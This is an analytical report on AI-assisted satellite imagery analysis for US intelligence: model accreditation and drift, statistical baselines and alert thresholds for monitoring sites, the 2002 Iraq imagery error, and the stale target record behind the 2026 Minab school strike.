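Public descriptions of accreditation leave unclear what a model has to do to pass. NGA (2024) said that accreditation evaluates the methods a program uses to develop and test its models, and how robust those methods are. MeriTalk (2025) described criteria for the accuracy, reliability and security compliance of the models themselves. These differ because a careful team could follow excellent procedures and honestly report that its model finds only 20 percent of launchers in snow. If accreditation assesses procedures, a user can trust the 20 percent figure but still has to decide whether it is good enough.

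A model card is a short standard document describing what a model is for, how its developers trained and tested it, and where it works badly. Whitworth said in May 2025 that NGA had established criteria for its own card, but he didn't say what they were. For the invented launcher model, a useful card would give the separate results for snow, the places and dates of the test images, the calibration results, and any uses for which the developers had not tested the model.

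By then NGA had accredited two models in about nine months. NGA Maven used one, and a partner elsewhere in the intelligence community had developed the other. Maven was already in wide use, and Whitworth spoke of its models in the plural, so some were presumably in service without accreditation. They may have passed other tests, but accreditation was apparently not yet a condition of use.

In 2026 NGA opened the process to companies through what SpaceNews described as a 90-day campaign. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) gave the closing date as July 21. Testers can use archived images, so a 90-day test can cover more than one season's weather.

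According to SpaceNews, firms with accredited models could have an advantage in competing for government contracts, because buyers would consider those models vetted for operational use. This gives companies a good reason to submit their models, but also to tune them to the test. A firm that keeps adjusting its model after failing and retesting it on the same images will gradually fit the model to those images, even if it never sees them. NGA can limit this by keeping the images secret and replacing some of them each time. Buyers who look only for accreditation could also easily miss its limits, since a model that has passed a test on ships in open water hasn't been vetted for finding launchers in a forest.

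### Models that take in more than pictures

Some newer models are multimodal, unlike the detectors behind the 2024 figures. They can combine optical, radar and infrared images with text reports, so they may keep working when cloud blocks one source. Pierson says that foundation models can already generalise across sensors and environments. In 2025 Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that NGA had at least three multimodal tests under way and was seeing gains in the speed and completeness of identification, but he gave no scores.

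Vision-language models answer questions about an image in words. There are good reasons to expect them to do better than older models, but they are harder to test. A model might correctly describe a picture as a naval port but miscount the ships and put one of them at the wrong pier, so description, counting and location each need a separate score. An analyst who wants to know whether a submarine has left needs accurate counts and locations, which a description score doesn't measure.

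Text in the model's input can also bias how it interprets an image. If a report mentions a launcher at a site, the model may label a vague shape there as a launcher because of the report. Whitworth wants several overlapping sources that point to the same identification. But if the model used the report to interpret the image, its label isn't independent of the report, even though it looks like a second source to the analyst. A tester can check for this by running the model again without the report, or with a false one added, and seeing how much the answer changes.

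### When the world moves on

A test result applies only to images from the period tested. Models lose accuracy as the images they receive become less like the ones they were trained on, a problem engineers call drift. This can happen when a country modifies its equipment or starts using a new type, or when the satellites change. Markham testified that NGA is preparing for commercial constellations with better resolution. Even sharper images can reduce a model's accuracy, because a familiar vehicle covers more pixels than it did in training.

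Deception is harder to plan for because the other side is trying to make the model fail. Camouflage usually lowers recall, and decoys lower precision. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He thought it worked better in large offensives, when targets aren't camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate for drones, which fly much closer to their targets than satellites do. Still, it suggests that a test on vehicles parked in the open may greatly overstate how well the model will do in a war. Decoys can also distort the test itself, because if the people who labelled the images mistook a decoy for a real launcher, the model gets credit for making the same mistake.

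Once a model is in use, an agency can easily monitor some signs of drift. For each sensor and region, it can track how many flags the model raises per image, how its confidence scores are distributed and what share of its flags analysts reject. None of these measures shows how much the model misses. A sudden change in any of them is a reason to investigate, though it may only mean that activity on the ground has changed.

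This is why Pierson objects to approval rules that treat a model as finished software and freeze it. Pierson wants retraining, updates and performance monitoring written into the original authorisation instead of added through later reviews. GAMBLER, an NGA system, already lets military units in the field train a new model for a specific need in hours or days instead of months. If approval took 90 days, the need might well have passed by then.

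Pierson is right that a frozen model will fall behind, but for testing purposes a retrained model is a different model. Suppose the developer of the launcher model retrains it with more snow scenes. It now finds seven of the ten launchers in snow instead of two, but only 80 of the 90 in clear weather instead of 86. Overall recall barely changes, from 88 to 87 percent, even though the new version is much better for a unit in the Arctic and worse for one in a desert, which would do better to keep the old version.

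One compromise is to approve the testing procedure once and then run the tests automatically on every new version. The agency would release an update only if it met the required level of performance in each set of conditions where people would use it. For important uses, the agency could also run the old and new versions side by side on incoming images for a while and have analysts review the images where the results differ. AGAIM could work this way, since NGA described it as an evaluation of development and test procedures, and Whitworth said he wanted it to be "swift and repeatable". NGA didn't say in its announcement whether a model has to be accredited again after an update.

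This compromise should be acceptable to Pierson, who also calls for permanent infrastructure to label images and to retrain and validate models. Its main drawback is the labeling it requires. Each re-test needs some old labeled images, to compare versions of the model, and some new ones that cover the latest equipment and sensors. Developers shouldn't train on either set. This will be practical for common aircraft at busy airfields. But if a launcher has appeared in only two photographs, an agency would have almost no idea of the model's recall even if it re-tested after every update, so analysts should keep searching for that launcher by eye.

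## Setting up automated monitoring of known sites

An airfield is a good place to follow the procedure for automated monitoring from the beginning, though most sites are harder.

### The site, the objects and the schedule

The analyst first draws a boundary around the site and picks what to count. *Object detection monitor*, a customer guide from the US imagery firm Maxar, gives an example with a square about 270 metres on a side, a model that finds vehicles, a cloud limit of 10 percent and an email address for notices.

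Even these simple settings can go wrong. If the boundary leaves out the overflow parking, the software will miss the aircraft that arrive when the main parking area is full, which is when the analyst most needs the count. Planet (2019), whose satellites photograph nearly all the world's land almost daily, defines its cloud figure as the share of the whole scene under cloud, so a low figure can mislead if a small site sits under the only cloud in the scene.

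A total count of aircraft would stay the same if 12 bombers replaced 12 fighters. Counting by type would reveal the swap, but detectors find some types much more reliably than others. Capella Space, which sells radar imagery, publishes its own scores for six classes of aircraft, including recall of 0.83 for heavy transports, 0.64 for bombers and only 0.52 for medium transports and special mission aircraft. If four bombers landed, a model with a recall of 0.64 would detect two or three of them on average. It would miss all four less than 2 percent of the time, provided its misses were unrelated. An analyst can therefore rely on it much more to detect the arrival of bombers than to count them.

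How often to take images depends on how long the activity lasts. If a bomber stays six hours and could arrive at any time, one image a day will catch about a quarter of its visits. According to Defense One's *Maxar launching AI-powered ‘predictive intelligence’ to spot crises before they happen*, a single satellite in low orbit can pass over a given spot about once a day. Firms get more frequent coverage by adding satellites or sharing the work with other firms. Extra passes help less if they all come at the same time of day, because morning images will always miss an aircraft that lands in the afternoon and leaves before dawn.

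### Counting objects or comparing images

Object detection finds the aircraft in each image separately, and software then compares the counts. Change detection compares images of the same place from different dates and marks the differences. It suits construction sites, where analysts usually want to know what is new rather than how many objects there are.

Images of a site differ even when nothing there has changed. In 2019 Planet described how its feeds for new roads and buildings handled this. Software identified the roads or buildings in each month's mosaic of images, but small differences in shadow and atmosphere made the results "flicker" from month to month. Planet reduced the flicker by smoothing each pixel's record over time before comparing the latest result with the previous one, but new roads then showed up late. The feeds also left out demolition and reported few changes in snowy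 months, so an analyst could easily mistake the effect of snow for a halt in construction. Planet may have improved these products since, but any system that waits for a change to persist will report it late.

Another solution is to image a site from the same position each time. SpaceNews' *As satellite imagery evolves, its role in operations comes into view* (2026) describes how the radar company Iceye monitored nine Iranian nuclear sites after US and Israeli strikes in 2025. Its satellites imaged all nine every day, at the same time and from the same angle, so differences between images were more likely to reflect changes on the ground. The images showed extensive damage and little sign of rebuilding. Robert Cardillo, who chairs the board of the US Geospatial Intelligence Foundation (USGIF), added that this applied only to places "where anyone could see them".

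### Building a baseline

The airfield in this example has 12 aircraft on average (all numbers here are invented). The detector has a recall of 0.9 and adds an average of half a false detection per image, so it reports an average of 11.3 aircraft (12 × 0.9 + 0.5). This is slightly below the true average, but it works as a baseline because the same errors affect every new image.

The analyst also needs to know how much the count normally varies. If aircraft come and go independently, the counts will roughly follow a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is the square root of the average, so here it is about 3.4 aircraft. The software would report between 8 and 14 aircraft on about seven days in ten.

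Aircraft counts at real airfields are less regular, so the analyst should measure the spread from the site's own history. A transport base might have 15 aircraft on weekdays and four or five at weekends. Its average would still be 12, but 12 aircraft on a Sunday would be very unusual. Separate baselines for weekdays and weekends solve this, though each is then based on fewer images.

Cloud cover can also corrupt the baseline, because a cloud-covered site produces no detections and software may record this as zero aircraft. If it did so on three days in ten, the reported average would fall from 11.3 to 7.9 and the standard deviation would rise from 3.4 to 5.9. A threshold three standard deviations above the average would then rise from about 21 aircraft to about 26, and the software would miss build-ups that fell between the two.

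Baselines can also go wrong gradually. If an airfield gains one aircraft a month and the baseline covers only the last three months, the baseline will rise along with the aircraft and the software may never flag the growth. Also comparing each month with the same month a year earlier would show it. And if a new version of the model raised recall from 0.9 to 0.95, the reported average would rise to 11.9 even if no aircraft had arrived. Planet's *Technical Specification* lists the model version among the details attached to each detection, so a user can see when the version changes. The best remedy is to rebuild the baseline by running the new version on the old images.

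### Setting the threshold

Suppose the analyst sets the threshold three standard deviations above the average, at about 21 aircraft, and the number at the airfield then rises from 12 to 18. The software will count 16.7 aircraft on average, but a flag requires a count of at least 22. Only about one image in eight will reach that number.

Averaging four images halves the standard deviation to about 1.7 and lowers the threshold to 16.3, just below the expected report of 16.7. An actual four-image average will vary around 16.7, so it will cross the threshold only about 56 percent of the time. With one image a day, the analyst also waits four days, or longer if there is cloud.

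Alternatively, the analyst can keep judging single images but lower the threshold to two standard deviations. The table compares the three rules for 300 such airfields, each with one clear image a day. The last two columns are for an airfield where the number has just risen to 18. The averaging rule takes images there in batches of four, starting on the day of the rise.

| Rule | False flags a week, all 300 sites | Chance of a flag on the first image | Chance of a flag within four images |
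|---|---|---|---|
| One image, three deviations (22 or more aircraft) | 6 | 12% | 41% |
| One image, two deviations (19 or more) | 47 | 32% | 78% |
| Four-image average, three deviations (above 16.3) | 1 | 0% | 56% |

The lower threshold is the quickest and catches the most, but it raises about seven times as many false flags as the higher one. That may be worthwhile, because at five minutes each, 47 false flags take an analyst about four hours a week, which is not much for 300 airfields. If the software tracked 20 types of object at every site and each type raised as many false flags, checking them would take 78 hours a week, or two full-time analysts. An agency could reasonably use the low threshold for a few types that matter most and averages for the rest.

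Averaging helps this much only if the four images are independent. Images taken an hour apart mostly show the same parked aircraft, so averaging them reduces the detector's errors but not the normal variation in traffic. Daily images have the same problem to a lesser degree if aircraft stay for a week.

Real detectors may also do worse than the invented one. Planet reports that its aircraft model has a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.78 for aircraft at least 20 metres long or wide. If all 12 aircraft were that big, the model would report about 10.8 on average, including 1.4 false detections. After the rise to 18, it would report about 15.4, just short of the four-image threshold of 15.7, so the analyst would want a fifth image. An F-16 fighter, at about 15 metres long, is below the size limit.

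Departures may matter more than arrivals, since bombers that have left could be on their way to a target. Three standard deviations below the average is about one aircraft, so a single image would trigger a flag only if the field were almost empty. If half the aircraft left, the software would report 5.9 and not flag the change. A four-image average of 5.9 would be flagged, because it is slightly below the lower threshold of 6.3.

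### Where a flag goes

A flag can go to an analyst, or it can prompt another satellite to take a closer look, which the industry calls tipping and cueing. *Aircraft Detection at Planetary Scale*, by Van Etten, Shermeyer and colleagues, gives an example of why a closer look helps. Planet's model seemed to keep missing one aircraft at a particular airfield. A sharper image showed that the aircraft was painted on the tarmac, so the model had been right not to detect it.

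In 2019 Planet's customers had to arrange such follow-ups by hand with its staff. Maxar, now called Vantor, has automated them for ships. According to Vantor's *Product Overview*, a ship's identification signal or a radar detection can prompt an optical satellite to take a picture. Maxar's *Sentry Data Sheet* (2025) lists a wait of four to eight hours between the tip and receiving the detections. A ship making 15 knots would travel between 110 and 220 kilometres in that time, so the optical satellite has to photograph a wide area or aim at where the ship is likely to be.

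Aircraft can also leave in that time, so the first count may have been correct even if the follow-up image shows the usual 12 aircraft. Follow-up images shouldn't go into the baseline, because the satellite took them only when something already looked unusual.

### What firms sell and what agencies get

*NRO, NGA & Space Force ISR Turf War Explained* (Collins, 2026) describes the National Reconnaissance Office as the US government's main buyer of commercial imagery, while NGA buys analytic products. Many of NGA's purchases go through two five-year contracts called Luno. Luno A replaced a contract for monitoring economic indicators and also covers military capabilities (NGA, 2024). NGA can spend up to $290 million through Luno A and $200 million through Luno B, but the six orders it had announced by July 2025 came to about $71 million (NGA, 2025).

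Two of those orders were for watching facilities. The first, worth $3.5 million, went to Maxar, which said it would identify aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars at many specified locations and deliver the results within hours of each image (Maxar, 2025). Satellogic, another imaging company, supplied extra satellites, and a separate firm helped validate the models. The second order was seven times as large and went to BlackSky, which was to detect similar objects and changes at specific areas of interest. BlackSky later won another seven-figure order for facility monitoring. Defence Industry Europe's *BlackSky secures seven-figure award under NGA Luno A Facility Monitoring Delivery Order* reports that BlackSky monitors more than 14 million square kilometres for NGA. That is nearly a tenth of the world's land area, so some of its work must go well beyond a list of known sites.

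These orders mainly supply NGA with detections, counts and changes. The larger second order suggests that NGA found the service worth having, but neither NGA nor the companies gave recall or precision figures when they announced the orders.

Sentry is Vantor's main commercial product of this kind. When announcing it, Maxar (2025) said that it could watch hundreds of sites by scheduling several companies' satellites, aligning their images and running detection models on them. The company also said that the Luno work had shaped the product. Wilczynski told Defense Daily that the software builds up patterns of behaviour, finds anomalies and relates them to military doctrine. The first two steps correspond to the baseline and threshold in the airfield example, and the third is interpretation.

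There is better evidence that Sentry can collect and process images quickly than that its results are accurate. Its data sheet lists five models and 52 subclasses of object but no accuracy scores. In *See it before it happens. Anywhere in the world*, Vantor promises to predict anomalies with "unprecedented accuracy" but again gives no figure.

Van Etten and colleagues report Planet's overall scores and explain how the company made its labels. Staff marked aircraft on sharp images taken within three minutes of the ordinary ones, transferred the marks to the ordinary images, and removed the roughly 2 percent of aircraft that had moved. The team used 85 percent of the data for training and 15 percent for testing, but doesn't say whether it kept the test airfields out of the training set. The model missed 22 of every 100 large aircraft in the company's own test, but Planet's sales material, *Aircraft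 Detection*, says customers can monitor every airfield, "ensuring you never miss a critical development".

Accounts of operational successes need similar caution. At the USGIF's 2026 symposium, its leaders praised BlackSky for spotting what looked like a Chinese amphibious exercise. By monitoring about 100 vessels, the company had noticed landing craft moving repeatedly between water, shore and barges, with civilian ferries nearby. The foundation's chief executive said this "suggested a military rehearsal". SpaceNews, which worked with the foundation to publish the examples, warned that details in this field can be "scant or hard to prove". Nobody reported how often similar patterns had turned out to be routine. The Iceye result is easier to trust because other companies can photograph the same Iranian sites.

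A buyer can get better evidence by choosing some of its own sites and asking the company to run the service on last year's images of them. The company should hand over every flag, including those that led to no finding, so the buyer's analysts can compare them with what they already know happened.

### More pictures, more trucks

Automated counts can also rise because satellites took more pictures. When two satellites cross an airfield on the same morning, Planet's "total" count includes the same parked aircraft twice. In the invented example, the total count would then average 22.6, enough to cross the threshold of about 21 with no new arrivals. Planet offered a "unique" count that leaves out any detection within 10 metres and 20 minutes of another, but an aircraft photographed again an hour later would still count as two.

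US intelligence made a similar mistake before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with human analysts reading the images. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies, stated that Iraq had resumed making mustard gas and nerve agents. It also stated that Iraq probably had 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, much of it added in the past year. Earlier in 2002 the agencies had estimated the stockpile at 10 to 100 tons and had not concluded that production had restarted.

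The new judgment about production was based mainly on satellite images, with only a few reports from human sources and intercepted communications. From March 2002, analysts saw trucks moving material to and from ammunition depots. At about 11 sites, they noticed signs that some of the cargo might be chemical weapons. The most important was the distinctive "Samarra-type" tanker truck, which Iraq had regularly used for chemical shipments in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. Unusual security and freshly levelled soil seemed to support this interpretation.

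The analysts then reasoned that if the tankers meant chemical weapons, frequent shipments meant that the weapons had already reached the army's supply system. From this they inferred that Iraq had added to its stockpile within the past year, and therefore that it was producing chemical agents again. If they were wrong about the tankers, the rest of the argument failed too.

Until 2000, most satellite images of Iraq supported the American and British patrols of the no-fly zones. During 2001 and 2002, the amount of imagery collected on suspected weapons programs more than doubled. In March 2002, the United States expanded its coverage of Baghdad and the suspect sites, and analysts began to see the new truck traffic that same month.

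Not all the analysts judging the trend knew about the extra collection. One who had helped plan it later said that constant feedback let analysts distinguish an increase in activity from an increase in collection. But two others at the CIA said they hadn't noticed any increase in collection.

The lack of a baseline mattered most at sites like the Al Musayyib Barracks, which was central to the case. Satellites had not photographed it regularly before March 2002 because nobody had linked it to chemical or biological weapons. Analysts therefore did not know its normal level of truck traffic, yet they confidently judged that the traffic had grown.

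After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and found no credible sign that production had resumed. It closely inspected two of the 11 sites, chosen because they had shown the strongest signs of chemical weapons, and found none. NGA reviewed the Al Musayyib images again, using the inspections and interviews with former commanders, and this time concluded that they showed ordinary maintenance and supply work. The tankers could have been carrying water or standing by in case of fire.

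Nobody can say exactly how much of the apparent increase came from the extra images. Misreading the tankers was the larger error, and analysts who had counted them perfectly would still have been wrong about what they carried. But if analysts had seen that the traffic was steady, or that they couldn't tell whether it had increased, they would have had much less reason to think Iraq had restarted production in the past year.

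### Reporting rates instead of totals

The basic correction is to divide sightings by the number of usable images. Suppose a satellite photographs a depot four times in February and 12 times in April, and tankers appear in one of the February images and three of the April images. Sightings have tripled, but the rate is still one in four. Reporting both counts also shows how weak the evidence is. With one sighting in four images, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from below 1 percent to about 81 percent.

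The analyst also has to choose the right thing to count. Suppose a tanker visits once a week and stays for three days. Weekly images will show about 43 percent of the visits, while daily images will show all of them. The visit count will therefore more than double when the satellite switches from weekly to daily images, even though traffic hasn't changed. The share of images with a tanker is the safer measure because it stays at about 43 percent on either schedule.

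Rates can still mislead if the list of sites changes. In another invented case, satellites take 20 images of five suspect sites, and two of the images show tankers, a rate of 10 percent. The next month, they take another 20 images of those sites, two of which again show tankers, and 20 images of five busy supply depots, eight of which show tankers. The combined rate is now 10 in 40, or 25 percent, though nothing has changed at the original sites. Analysts can avoid this error by comparing only sites that had regular coverage in both periods. This rule would have excluded Al Musayyib from any claim about a trend.

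Follow-up images can inflate the sighting rate even at a single site. If a sighting prompts the satellite to return for the next three days and the tanker is still parked there, each visit adds another sighting. Analysts can prevent this by calculating the rate only from images on the routine schedule. They might then report that tankers appeared in one of four routine images in February and three of 12 in April, and that nobody watched the site regularly before February.

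Software could put most of this information beside every count. Each detection in Planet's feed already includes the time of the image, its cloud cover and the model version. But a list of detections has no entry for a clear image of an empty airfield, so the user has to get the number of usable images from the image catalogue. Planet's published fields also don't include the reason for taking an image, so the people who order the images would have to record it.

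## Keeping site records current: the Minab school strike

Automated monitoring starts from a list that gives each site's location and purpose. Software can count vehicles at a site for years without anyone checking whether the description is still true. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, and the people preparing US targets apparently thought it still was.

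Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the lowest, 156 people including 120 children. The highest comes from Iranian state media, which reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The best-documented count is by Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, which has named 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. The AP treats 168 as state media's figure for all the dead, so some of the disagreement may come from confusing a total with a count of children.

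### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite images show roughly when the school building was walled off from the base. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) found that a wall had separated the two since 2015, and that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. In 2022 more walls went up around what is now a medical clinic in the same complex. Amnesty International's analysis, which Air Force Times reported, gives a wider range for the first wall, 2013 to 2016, because the range depends on which images the analyst has.

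The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that a US analyst flagged the changes in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. A US official gave the AP a similar account, saying that an analyst identified the building as a school up to seven years ago but that word didn't spread far enough among the staffs and agencies involved.

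The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs it and is years late in replacing it with a more automated system called MARS. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, so an analyst could record a correct observation in one of them and reasonably assume that was enough, without updating MIDB.

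According to the Los Angeles Times investigation, staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its database entry. What they checked isn't public. They may have confirmed, correctly, that the compound was still a Guard base without asking what each building was for.

The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, as The Decoder notes. The age of the imagery doesn't explain the strike very well, because a picture from 2019 would already have shown the wall, the separate entrances and the play area. The description in the database was therefore probably even older than the picture, and newer imagery alone might not have helped. Somebody may also have confused the age of the imagery with the age of the analyst's note, since both figures point to 2019.

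Accounts differ on how the record listed the building. One person told the Washington Post that it was listed as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot target in the same area but couldn't say whether the missile had hit the wrong building. The Los Angeles Times investigation described it as listed as a naval facility. In March, the strike could still plausibly have resulted from wrong coordinates rather than an error in the record. Later reporting makes an error in the record more likely, because the AP's official said that target developers didn't know the building was a school.

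The Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts instructing users to re-verify old intelligence, according to three sources in a CNN report of July 7, summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* describes the alerts as automated. Senior commanders bypassed them and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

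If this is correct, it's the most damaging part of the sequence, because it would mean commanders knew that some of their information was too old and had a chance to check it. Many outlets have repeated the claim, but they all rely on the same three anonymous people. Cohen, who also reports for CNN, implies that the school's own entry was among those with a warning but doesn't describe the warning itself.

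### The investigation

The military quickly worked out that it had probably hit the school. Cohen reports that staff finished the first two of the usual three stages of damage assessment within a week. On March 11 the New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found that officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data.

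In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, go back over all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered this stage. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. A US official disagreed, saying that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage and that the two couldn't run at the same time. One of Cohen's sources said they could have run at the same time.

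A general from outside CENTCOM led that investigation and reportedly submitted findings in April. CENTCOM then kept them for further examination because, the official said, the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Members of Congress demanded the results in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). By comparison, after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

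Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed an October Bloomberg story that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect the report's release before November 3, although it had been nearly finished for months. On November 26, after the elections, O'Connor wrote in Newsweek that the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings. President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States carried out the strike. Until the findings come out, the account of what happened inside the military depends mainly on leaks.

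### Old records, fast software and too few reviewers

Albergotti blames the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists before a war. Good evidence supports this. The building was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, and a former senior defense official told the Washington Post they would be surprised if it wasn't. Old records were also a problem before the current software was in use. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

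"Human error" is a loose description, because the analyst saw the changes and wrote them down, but the organisation had no reliable way to get that note to the people choosing targets. A more careful analyst in 2019 would have made no difference unless they also knew which database mattered and had somebody to update it.

Many people also suspect that the Maven Smart System was at fault. The Washington Post reported that while planners prepared for the war, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, with help from Anthropic's language model Claude. A former senior defense official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that analysts at the DIA and NGA also use Maven to build target databases. The official said that once a building is in such a database, it might not be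 reviewed again until a strike is under consideration.

This suggests how software could have compounded the original mistake without causing it. Maven could have taken in an old description and presented it alongside current data, with a precise location and a high priority. A planner looking at a display that seemed current would have had little reason to suspect that one field was more than ten years old. But no published account traces the Minab building through Maven step by step. The New York Times attributed the coordinates to CENTCOM officers, who may or may not have used Maven to create them. Albergotti's sources said that AI mostly helps the military with unknown or moving targets, not with fixed ones already on a list.

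The pace of strikes matters even if Maven handled every entry correctly. If one target record in 500 described a civilian building as military, a campaign that struck 50 targets would have about a 10 percent chance of hitting at least one such building. A campaign that struck 1,000, roughly the number the United States hit in Iran in the first 24 hours, would hit two on average. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that false assumptions often caused civilian deaths long before AI, and that AI that simply copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

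O'Connor writes that media reports have attributed the strike partly to "an over-reliance on AI", but doesn't say who relied on which system, or for what. CNN's sources say the software warned that the records were old and people went ahead anyway. If they are right, the failure to check wasn't due to automation bias, with staff trusting software to find the stale records for them, although commanders may still have trusted Maven too much in other ways.

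The third explanation is that too few people were available to review so many sites. The Post's source said that the number of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts working at CENTCOM. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and three people familiar with vetting said that older targets may not have been rechecked. Jack Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people for the jobs.

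The Pentagon also had fewer people working on civilian protection. Wes Bryant, who worked at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the AP that Hegseth's cuts to the center stopped its work on updating "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Staff already knew the lists were out of date. It isn't public whether the Minab school was on one.

A shortage of reviewers explains the decade of neglect better than it explains the final approval. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes an estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to examine one day of Maxar's imagery. But checking a target list requires images only of the places on the list. At half an hour each, re-checking 1,000 opening-day targets would take 500 hours, or a working week for 13 analysts. Half an hour is a guess, and some targets would need much longer. But the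 United States and Israel chose when to start this war and had already spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites.

The old record is the best-supported cause. The reported decision to bypass the warnings is the most important possible cause to confirm, because it was the last chance to catch the mistake. There isn't enough evidence to say how much Maven contributed.

### Would comparing images have caught it?

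Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. The changes in the imagery were subtle to a person but suited to software that compares pictures. A simple internet search would also have found the school, which had its own website and appeared in Iranian business listings that Reuters scanned.

But reviewers had to request a computer comparison, and military experts told Albergotti it was unclear whether anyone had requested one for Minab. Neither CENTCOM nor the Pentagon has said.

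Going by the Washington Post's dates, whether a comparison would have worked depends on when the older image was taken.

| Older image | Newer image | Changes a comparison could show |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2016 | The school's wall and separate entrances |
| 2019 | Early 2026 | The clinic's walls, but not the school's |
| 2013 | Early 2026 | The school's wall, entrances and play area, and the clinic's walls |

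A system that compared each new image only with the one before it would have had one good chance to flag the school's wall, in 2015 or 2016. If nobody acted on that flag, later comparisons would not have raised it again, because both images would have shown the wall. A check in 2026 that started from the reported seven-year-old imagery would have missed the wall for the same reason. To test whether a site's description is still correct, software has to compare a current image with the one the analyst used to write the description.

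A flag for a new wall isn't enough to identify a school, because military bases often build walls and gates, and over ten years most sites on a long list will have changed somehow. An analyst would want the software to prioritize certain combinations of changes, such as a wall that separates one building from the rest of a base together with a new entrance from the street. Searching maps and business listings is a useful second check because it can supply the name of the place. Some targeting experts have proposed an automatic check against services like Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch.

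The more serious problem with the argument is that a person or software had already detected the change. The New Arab reports that, by the account of one of CNN's sources, another surveillance tool had registered the changes, but the target database never received that information. The source may have been describing the 2019 note, or may have meant that software detected the conversion on its own. In either case, if another detector had sent correct results to the same disconnected tool, target developers would not have seen them either. Automatic comparison would probably have helped at Minab only if its result had appeared in the target record itself.

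### Keeping a record current

Every entry needs a review date, but that alone isn't enough, since the Minab entry reportedly went through several reviews. The record should separately give the date of the image behind the description, the date someone last confirmed the building's use, and the evidence they used. Opening the file or confirming that a base is still a base shouldn't reset the confirmation date. Large sites also need a date for each building, because "naval base" was a fair description of most of the Minab compound but was disastrously wrong for the school.

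Checking every building once a year takes less work than it may seem. For a hypothetical list of 5,000 sites with ten buildings each, at half an hour per building, the reviews would take 25,000 hours a year, or about 14 full-time analysts. Automatic comparison could let analysts spend less time on buildings that look unchanged since their descriptions were written. But a building can become a school without any visible construction, so analysts would still need to search other sources occasionally.

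Someone also has to be responsible for each entry. In the US database, every target has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency assigned to keep its entry up to date. But the person who explained this to the Washington Post could say only that either CENTCOM's intelligence staff or the DIA was probably responsible for the Minab entry. The record itself may have been clearer, but if people familiar with the process have to guess, an analyst elsewhere who spots a mistake may not know whom to tell.

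The encyclopedia number could solve part of this problem if every tool attached analysts' notes to it. A note like the one from 2019 would then appear in the main record, whichever tool the analyst used. The note should also mark the description as disputed until the owner accepts or rejects the note, because otherwise it could still go unread at the bottom of a long file.

A disputed entry shouldn't come off the target list automatically. Analysts make mistakes, and an enemy could easily put a fake school on a map to protect an arms depot. But nobody should strike the building before resolving the dispute.

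According to CNN's sources, commanders could bypass the Pentagon's alerts about overdue reviews and still approve the targets. A mandatory block would prevent approval until somebody had finished the review, and any exception would need a named officer and a written reason. The Decoder reports that formal vetting of the intelligence behind a target is optional under current US doctrine, and that it is unclear whether CENTCOM used it before the war. One former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. If that's the normal view, making vetting compulsory for planned strikes on fixed sites shouldn't add much of a burden.

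Human Rights Watch explains in *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) that the laws of war also require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Very little verification may be feasible under fire, but before a war it has planned, an attacker can usually look again at a building that has stood in the same place for decades.

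If most of the list were overdue when a war began, commanders would have to either delay much of the campaign or override the stop hundreds of times, and they would probably override it. So the agency has to do most of the reviews in peacetime, starting with the sites that war plans would strike first. Commanders should also know well in advance what share of the reviews is overdue. If it's 5 percent, analysts can clear the backlog in days.

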